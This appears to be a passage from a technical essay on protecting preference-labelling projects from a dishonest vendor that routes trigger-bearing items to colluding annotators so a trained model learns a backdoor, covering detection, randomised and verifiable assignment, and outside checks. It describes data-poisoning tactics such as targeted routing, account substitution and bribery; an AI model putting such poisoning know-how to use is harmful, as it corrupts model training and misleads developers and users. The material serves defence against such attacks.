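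The experiments used separate sets of images from five contributors. When one contributor was an attacker who supplied 10% of the data, an ordinary model correctly classified only 0.5% of traffic signs that carried the trigger. A vote among five models, one per contributor, got 97.6% right. The vote did nearly as well when three of the five contributors were attackers. Each attacker used a different trigger and target, so each trigger affected only one model.

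If three of five contributors colluded on the same trigger, they would win the vote. In labelling, the method also depends on what counts as a contributor. A separate model for each annotator would learn from only about 300 labels. If the client divided 1,000 annotators into ten random groups, each group would contain about five of the 50 colluders. Under full routing, those five would supply all of the group's labels on the trigger, so each of the ten models could learn the backdoor.

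### Gold items that resemble the targeted ones

Gold items can catch colluders if the items contain the trigger and nobody at the vendor recognises them as tests. Under full routing, a gold item about the targeted medicine goes to three colluders, who all vote wrongly. Three honest annotators who are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong on only 0.8% of items, so even two such results on one subject would be strong evidence of a problem.

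Gold items are hard to keep secret if the client reuses them. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) notes that workers can compare their tasks and identify the ones that recur. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2019) demonstrated this with colluding workers in *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*. They found that a larger gold set would help, but raising its share from 4.4% to 12.4% of items would add 54% to the cost of the labelling they studied. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a defence that disguises gold items from Sybil accounts by varying who receives them. This defence offers little protection if the vendor controls the queue.

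A client can avoid the problem by choosing the test items after the vendor delivers its labels. The client draws some ordinary items from the finished dataset and has its own experts label them. The vendor can't recognise the test items during labelling because they haven't been chosen yet.

Random selection is inefficient when the trigger is rare. A sample of 1,000 items from the 100,000 would contain 2.5 targeted items on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. But honest majorities would also be wrong on about 104 of the sampled items, and unanimously wrong on about eight, so two or three targeted items wouldn't stand out.

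Spreading the same 1,000 checks across topics works much better. Suppose the client divides the dataset into 200 topics and checks five items from each. If every item in one topic is routed to colluders, all five checked items will have unanimous, wrong labels. With honest annotators, only about one topic in 1,600 would have two or more unanimous errors among its five checked items. But if only a tenth of a topic's items contain the trigger, five checks have a 41% chance of including at least one of them.

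### False alarms

Honest experts can produce the same pattern as colluders. A small pool of them will share many items and usually agree, because they know the subject. Comparing them only with other qualified people reduces the risk of mistaking them for colluders. To reduce it further, someone outside the pool has to judge whether their labels are right.

Shared instructions can make a whole workforce agree on an answer that the client considers wrong. If the vendor's training material says a complete answer about medicine must include a dose, annotators may prefer answers that give one even when the dose is unsafe. The client should ask for the instructions and the dates on which they changed. A training effect should appear in the votes of everyone who received the training, regardless of how the vendor assigned the items.

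Annotators may also agree because they copy answers from AI models, and different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. More accurate models may make the problem worse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such models' errors were more alike.

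AI use affects annotators' votes but not their task assignments. If annotators agree suspiciously often on every topic and the number of people on each topic looks normal, copying explains the agreement better than routing does.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives clients a more direct test for copying. The client has an AI model label some of the items, then measures how much annotators agree beyond what those labels explain. An annotator gains a point for matching a colleague's answer on the same item, and loses a point if their answer also matches the colleague's answer on a different item that the AI gave the same label. Someone who copies the AI scores close to zero on average.

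The researchers tested the method on 10,461 preference comparisons, replacing some annotators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always chose the most common label. The method ranked a cheat as more suspicious than an honest annotator 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for the other methods. Some honest annotators still scored below the average cheat. The method worked best when the client used the same AI model as the copiers.

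A low score can support an innocent explanation for excessive agreement, but a high score doesn't rule out collusion. Suppose the client's AI prefers the answer that declines a harmful request, and three colluders choose the one that complies. Their agreement can't come from copying that AI, so the method counts it as human judgement and scores it highly. Unanimous votes that contradict several AI models are therefore worth checking early, although honest experts will sometimes be right when the models share a mistake.

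### What to do with a suspicious result

A low number of annotators on a topic is evidence that assignment wasn't random within the group the client compared. It doesn't show whether the labels are wrong or whether anyone intended harm. The client should keep the suspicious items out of training, preserve the records and have people the vendor didn't choose label the items again, without seeing the original votes.

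Relabelling 250 items with three votes each takes 750 votes, compared with 300,000 for the whole project. If colluders falsified all 250 labels and the new annotators are each right 80% of the time, the new majority will contradict the old one on about 224 items. If the original annotators were honest and also right 80% of the time, the two majorities will differ on about 47. Preference labels also vary with taste, so the client should relabel some items that aren't under suspicion and see how often those labels change.

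If the new labels mostly match the old ones, the client can restore the items to the training set and ask the vendor what procedures led to the unusual assignment. If most of the labels change, the client can use the new ones and ask the vendor who set the eligibility rule and why. Either way, it should wait for the vendor's answers before accusing any annotator, because an honest annotator can't choose which items they receive.

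## Taking assignment out of the vendor's control

Detection starts only after the items are labelled, and it relies on records that the vendor produces. A client that assigns the items itself can prevent most targeted routing, and it has its own record of who should have labelled each item. The vendor still recruits, trains and pays the annotators, but it no longer decides which of them see the items about a particular medicine.

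### Running the draw

The client needs labelling software that it controls. It can then assign the work as follows:

1. The vendor gives the client a numbered list of annotators and their qualifications before it sees any items.
2. The client numbers the items and mixes the topics, so that no batch consists mainly of one subject.
3. For each item, the software draws three qualified people at random, followed by an ordered list of substitutes.
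4. Only the people drawn can see the item, and only once they open it. Their votes go straight to the client.
5. If someone can't label an item, the next substitute on the list takes it, and the vendor has to give a reason.

Getting the list of annotators before the vendor sees the items keeps the vendor from tailoring the list to them. The client still has to say which skills it needs, and a request for pharmacists reveals something about the items. The client should therefore ask for the broadest qualification that will do, which also keeps the pool large.

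The vendor can still influence a random draw by reporting honest annotators as unavailable until colluders hold two of the three places on an item. If 50 of 1,000 annotators collude, the vendor would have to report an average of about 36 people as unavailable per item, or about 9,000 over 250 targeted items, which is far too many to pass as ordinary absence. But if a topic has only ten qualified annotators and three of them collude, two or three reported absences per item are enough, and the vendor could blame illness or holidays. The client should therefore count reported absences by topic as well as in total.

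Random assignment also has practical drawbacks. If 1,000 people share 25,000 items that need three votes each, they label 75 items each on average, but with independent draws about one person in 20 labels fewer than 58 or more than 92. Items wait longer when the person drawn is off duty. Drawing only from people on shift is faster, but it lets the vendor influence the pool by choosing who works when, so the client should keep the order of the items secret.

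### A draw that both sides can check

A vendor accused of bad labelling might reply that the client rigged the assignments, so both sides benefit from a random draw that either can verify.

*Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, picked ten committee members from about 100 volunteers. The organiser publishes a numbered list of volunteers, an exact formula and the names of random sources whose results are not yet known, such as a government lottery on a given date. After the lottery, anyone can put the winning numbers into the formula and get the same ten names.

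The formula uses a hash function, which turns any text into a large, unpredictable number and always gives the same number for the same text. To adapt it to labelling, the client could hash the lottery result together with the item's number. Dividing the hash by 1,000 leaves a remainder from 0 to 999, and adding one gives the first annotator's position on the list. The client then removes that person from the list, divides a second hash by 999 to pick the next, and so on. The same procedure produces the ordered substitutes.

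Most of Eastlake's advice concerns things that had gone wrong in practice. Stock prices make poor random sources because exchanges suspend trading and companies merge. The last source to report should supply much of the randomness, because someone with even slight influence over it could work out which result they wanted. The organiser must never add or delete names after publishing the list, since that changes who gets picked. The organiser leaves people whose eligibility is in doubt on the list and skips them if the draw selects them. A labelling project that lasts for months could add new staff on fixed dates, with a new list and a new draw for later items.

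If the draw were fully public, colluders would know in advance who shares their items. To prevent this, the client can pick a secret number, publish its hash before the lottery, and include the secret in the formula. The client reveals the secret after the vendor has delivered the labels, so the vendor can check it against the hash and repeat every draw. The vendor couldn't have predicted the assignments without the secret, and the client couldn't have chosen the secret to suit the lottery result because it had already published the hash.

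Bettinger and colleagues generate the random number from messages on a shared public ledger instead of a lottery. Participants choose whether to post, and the software derives the number from who posted and in what order. Colluders can wait until everyone else has posted before deciding what to do, so only each person's first message counts. With 100 participants there are about 10^158 possible results, but a small group may produce too few. A public lottery is simpler for a client and a vendor.

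### Designing who shares items

A client can also plan the assignment graph so that no small group shares many items. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) does this for a network of computers, called workers, that train a model together. Some workers may return false results, and they may choose those results jointly. A central server sends each task to several workers and accepts the majority result.

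In one version, 15 workers share 25 tasks. Each task goes to three workers, and each worker gets five tasks. The tasks can be arranged in a five-by-five grid, with each worker assigned a line of five cells that wraps around at the edges. The lines run in three directions, with five parallel lines in each. Parallel lines never meet, and lines in different directions meet in exactly one cell, so any two workers share at most one task.

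The alternative is to divide the workers into five fixed groups of three and give each group a fifth of the work. Two adversaries in the same group then control everything the group does. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy calculated the damage done when an attacker who knows the assignments picks the most harmful set of workers to control.

| Adversaries among 15 workers | Tasks corrupted, spread design | Tasks corrupted, fixed groups | Tasks corrupted, no redundancy |
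|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 13% |
| 3 | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 27% |
| 5 | 32% | 40% | 33% |
| 6 | 48% | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | 56% | 60% | 47% |

The spread design helps most against a few adversaries. With six adversaries, both designs do worse than having no redundancy, because two well-placed adversaries can outvote an honest worker.

The same idea gives a simple limit for labelling. If no two annotators share more than one item, c colluders can hold the majority on at most

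c × (c − 1) / 2

three-vote items, because each such item uses up at least one pair of colluders. Three colluders can therefore control at most three items, and ten can control at most 45. They would need at least 23 people to control 250 items, and those items would also have to be the ones containing the trigger. There is plenty of room for such a design in a large project. With 1,000 annotators, 25,000 three-vote items create 75,000 pairings, and there are 499,500 possible pairs.

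Annotators who always work in the same teams of three are like the fixed groups in ByzShield, so a client should avoid such teams even if it trusts the vendor.

An assignment design doesn't help if the vendor can change it. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy assume that the central server is reliable, but in targeted routing the attacker assigns the tasks. If the vendor can swap people after the client has planned the graph, it can still route all 250 items to three colluders. The client therefore has to enforce the design in its own software and randomly assign annotators to positions in it.

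### What conferences have learned from random assignment

Scientific conferences have tested random assignment on a large scale because some reviewers try to get particular papers. Reviewers bid for the papers they want, and software assigns papers based on the bids and how well each reviewer's expertise fits each paper. A dishonest reviewer can bid for a friend's paper to praise it or for a rival's paper to reject it.

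In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) cap the probability of matching any reviewer with any paper. The software finds the probabilities that give the best average fit within the cap, then randomly draws an assignment using them. With a cap of 50%, no reviewer has more than an even chance of getting a particular paper, whatever they bid.

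On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine learning conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, a 50% cap kept the total match score at 90.8% of the best possible. In a simulation, a reviewer bid for one target paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, a paper's eighth-best match never got it without bidding but always got it by bidding this way, and the 100th-best match got it more than a quarter of the time. The cap held the success rate to 50% or less.

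The match score is only a prediction of how good a review will be. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) used data from actual reviews at a small workshop and at AAAI 2022, an AI conference with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. It estimated that randomising assignments reduced review quality only marginally. Most labelling needs less specialised knowledge than reviewing a research paper, so randomising assignments probably reduces label quality even less.

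A cap on each annotator's chance of getting an item is useful in labelling when some annotators suit the item much better than others, but it requires a large enough pool. With three votes per item, a 50% cap needs at least six eligible people and a 10% cap needs 30. A cap also limits individuals better than groups. If the cap is Q, the chance that at least two of c colluders get the same item can be as high as c × Q / 2. With a 10% cap, that is 15% for three colluders and 100% for 20, so the cap does not guarantee any protection against the larger group. When annotators are interchangeable, an equal draw from 1,000 people is far stricter, since each person has only a 0.3% chance of getting a three-vote item.

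Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) report in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* that several AAAI conferences have used the capped method and that OpenReview, a widely used conference system, offers it. They also found that it can make assignments less random than necessary. If three reviewers suit three papers equally well, a 50% cap may give each paper only two possible reviewers, although giving all three an equal chance would produce equally good matches. Their method adds a mathematical reward for more even probabilities.

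Conferences can also avoid assigning connected reviewers to the same paper. Limiting the chance that each possible pair shares a paper is computationally intractable in general, but Jecmen and colleagues found an efficient method for reviewers who fall into separate groups, such as universities. In their test, keeping members of the same 15-person group off the same paper caused no loss beyond that from the 50% cap. A labelling client could do the same with offices, teams or subcontractors. If all the colluders worked for one subcontractor, each three-vote item would have at most one colluder, who could not outvote the two honest people. Bettinger and colleagues similarly propose choosing people who are far apart in a social network, and suggest that a company's organisation chart could be used in place of the network.

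*Looking for Bidding Teammates*, from September 2026, studies reviewers who recruit one another on social media and agree to exchange favourable reviews. In its simulation, the strongest attackers disguised their bids, traded favours in a ring and manipulated the expertise scores, and they got the paper they wanted 67.3% of the time. Capping the assignment probabilities reduced this to 31.1% and kept 96.8% of the match quality for honest reviewers. A rule against two reviewers assessing each other's papers reduced it only to 66.5%.

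Random assignment also made it harder for colluders to check on one another. A partner who wasn't assigned a colluder's paper might have broken the deal by not bidding, or might have bid and been unlucky. In the model without randomisation, colluders could enforce the deal by dropping a partner after three to five misses in a row. With randomisation, no limit worked, because they had to allow at least seven misses to avoid dropping loyal partners through bad luck, but allowing more than five gave partners no reason to keep bidding.

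This second benefit may not carry over to labelling, because a vendor that sees the votes can easily check whether colluders did as they promised. If votes went directly to the client, the vendor would have to rely on the colluders' word or on evidence such as screenshots.

### Attackers who react to the assignment

A random draw protects the client only if the attacker picks the colluders before seeing it. In *Adversarial Task Assignment*, Hajaj and Vorobeychik (2018) extend their earlier model of an attacker who strikes after the assignment, and let this attacker disable several workers. The client wants to complete as much valuable work as possible after the attack.

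Without an attacker, the client would do best to give every task to the most accurate worker, but this is the worst plan when there is an attacker. When all tasks are equally valuable and the budget allows at most one assignment per task, the client's best plan is to give each task to a single worker and spread the tasks over several of the most accurate workers. An efficient algorithm can find the best division. When some tasks matter more than others, assigning several workers to one task can be better, and finding the best plan becomes computationally intractable in general.

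Hajaj and Vorobeychik found that a fixed assignment did nearly as well as a randomised one when one worker was attacked. Randomisation may still help against routing, because their model lets the attacker target any worker, whereas colluding annotators have usually agreed to collude before the client assigns the items.

A vendor that learns the random assignments early could still try to bribe the annotators chosen. If three annotators are drawn from a pool of 1,000 for each of 250 targeted items, the vendor would need to bribe at least about 280 people to control two votes on every item. That would be much harder to arrange and keep secret than a deal with three people. Bribery would be easier in a pool of ten, so the client should reveal assignments as late as possible when the pool is small.

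*Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues, May 2026) proves that a network of computers can finish a large calculation correctly, with high probability, when any fixed share of the workers below 100% is adversarial. A reliable supervisor draws workers at random, and honest workers need little computation to check whether a result is right.

The simplest version gives each task to enough workers that at least one is very likely to be honest. If 90% of workers are adversarial, a random group of 44 includes an honest one more than 99% of the time. Only correct results pass the check, so it doesn't matter that the honest worker is outnumbered. The full method assigns workers in turn and lets later workers reuse correct results, so honest workers perform each task only slightly more than once on average.

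A client that assigns tasks itself can supply the reliable supervisor and, if it can trust the list of annotators, the random draw. Most preference labels still lack the easy check, because deciding whether a label is right takes as much judgement as making it. Choosing the better of two replies to a worried patient is an example. Computer code is one exception, because the client can run both answers against a set of tests, and a correct result is better evidence than any number of votes.

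### Who is behind each account

The main objection to client-run assignment is that the client chooses only the accounts, and the vendor still decides who uses them. Suppose the draw for an item selects accounts 112, 540 and 871. The vendor can give those three logins to colluders, who then label the item. If the same three people did this for all 250 targeted items, they would cast all 750 votes, but the client's record would show about 528 different accounts, as expected under random assignment.

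The method of Bettinger and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming a trusted list, such as a register of citizens, in which each entry is one real person. Voters missing from the list can complain, but nobody complains about an invented annotator, and an honest annotator may never learn that someone else used their account. Peer review has had this problem too, and Jecmen and colleagues report that some authors have invented reviewer identities to get the reviewers they wanted.

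An identity check at registration, run by someone other than the vendor, can establish that each account belongs to a different real person. This makes it harder for three colluders to hold 50 accounts, but it doesn't show who is using an account months later. Repeating the check at random moments during work can catch some handovers, but only if the other person is using the account at that moment.

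No identity check can show that a person is honest. Bettinger and colleagues count anyone who takes a bribe, or whose account an attacker has stolen, as a malicious participant. A vendor can also fill the list with real people who have agreed to collude.

Revealing each item only when the annotator opens it makes substitution considerably harder. The vendor doesn't know in advance which items mention the medicine, so it has three ways to get colluders to the right ones:

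- It can let colluders run many accounts all the time, but they would need about half of the accounts to win half of the targeted items.
- It can tell honest annotators to hand over any item about the medicine, but then about 528 people would receive at least one such item and know about the instruction.
- It can install software that watches annotators' screens and calls in a colluder when the name appears.

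The third is the most practical for a vendor that supplies the computers. The client's software can look for signs of it, such as an unusual delay between opening an item and voting, or one device signing in to dozens of accounts. Honest annotators who share office computers can produce the same signs.

The client can also ask each annotator to check a private list of the items labelled under their name and report any errors directly to the client. An honest account holder can then point out work that someone else did. This restores part of the protection that voters get from a public list. It doesn't help when the account holder is invented or a willing participant, and there is no known test of any of these measures against a dishonest labelling vendor.

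### Votes from outside the vendor

Votes from people with no connection to the vendor remain useful even if the vendor controls every account. Suppose outsiders label a random 2% of the 25,000 items, with one vote each and without seeing the earlier votes. Those 500 votes include about five on the 250 targeted items. If honest people disagree on 30% of ordinary items, which is within the range in published preference datasets, the chance that outsiders would reject all five of the vendor's labels through ordinary disagreement is

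0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.24%

This would be strong evidence if the client already suspected the medicine. But if the client searched 100,000 phrases with five checked items each, about 240 would show disagreements on all five by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, the client would need at least 14 checked items on a phrase, with a disagreement on every one.

Outsiders also make mistakes. If they are right 80% of the time, they will reject all five false labels in only 33% of cases. The number of targeted items in the sample also varies, with about a one-in-eight chance of two or fewer.

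The client could detect false labels more easily with the same 500 votes by concentrating them on subjects where a backdoor would do the most harm. It could list 20 sensitive topics, such as particular medicines, weapons or elections, and have outsiders label 25 items from each. Honest labels on a topic would produce seven or eight disagreements on average, while false labels would produce about 20. The table assumes that the targeted medicine is on the list and that the random sample includes exactly five targeted items.

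| How the client uses 500 outside votes | Disagreements needed to flag a topic | Chance of flagging a falsified topic | Chance of flagging an honest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2% of items | 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.24% |
| Random 2% of items | 4 or more of 5 | 74% | 3.1% |
| 25 items on each of 20 topics | 16 or more of 25 | 98% | 0.05% |

Even across all 20 topics, the aimed check has less than a 1% chance of a false alarm. It finds nothing if the attacker picked a topic that the client didn't think to list, so it makes sense to keep part of the budget for random checks. The vendor shouldn't know which topics are on the list.

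Steinhardt and colleagues have the client rate its own sample only after everyone else has finished, so that dishonest raters can't adapt to it. But their mathematical guarantee is hard to use directly in a labelling project. If 90% of raters are reliable and the client wants the best half of the items and accepts a 10% loss of quality, their formula requires about 27,000 ratings per person, ignoring constants. They say this number could probably be lower.

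**Splitting the votes between vendors.** A client can also get outside votes without buying more votes in total. If three unconnected vendors each supply one of the three votes on every item, a single dishonest vendor is like a lone colluder, whose false label wins only when at least one of the two honest annotators makes a mistake. If honest annotators are right 80% of the time, about 90 of the 250 targeted labels would be wrong, compared with 26 if everyone were honest and 250 under full routing.

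Many labels on the medicine would still be wrong, but most would be right. In the simplified reward model described earlier, the margin in favour of the better answer would fall from 2.15 to 0.58 but stay positive, so the model wouldn't learn the backdoor. The vendors must be separate in practice, because if two of them use the same subcontractor, that firm can supply two of the three votes.

The client can have an AI model label all 25,000 items instead of guessing which ones to check. Suppose the model's labels differ from 30% of honest labels and 80% of false ones. On the 250 targeted items, they would then differ from about 200 of the annotators' labels, compared with about 75 if the annotators were honest. If the model's errors were independent, a gap that large would stand out even in a search of 100,000 phrases.

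An AI model's errors often cluster by subject. It may misapply the client's rules on medical advice and so contradict nearly every honest label about a medicine. It may also reproduce the colluders' false preference if its developer trained it on labels from the same vendor. A high rate of disagreement between the model and the vendor's annotators therefore doesn't show which is wrong, and the vendor may be at fault even when the rate is low.

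The client can instead use the AI judge to decide where to send human votes. Suppose it compares 1,000 topics, and the judge is badly wrong about 20 of them. With the targeted topic, that makes 21 to investigate. If outsiders label 25 items from each, they cast 525 votes, about the same as in the random check. In this example, the judge's mistakes add 500 human votes but don't change any labels.
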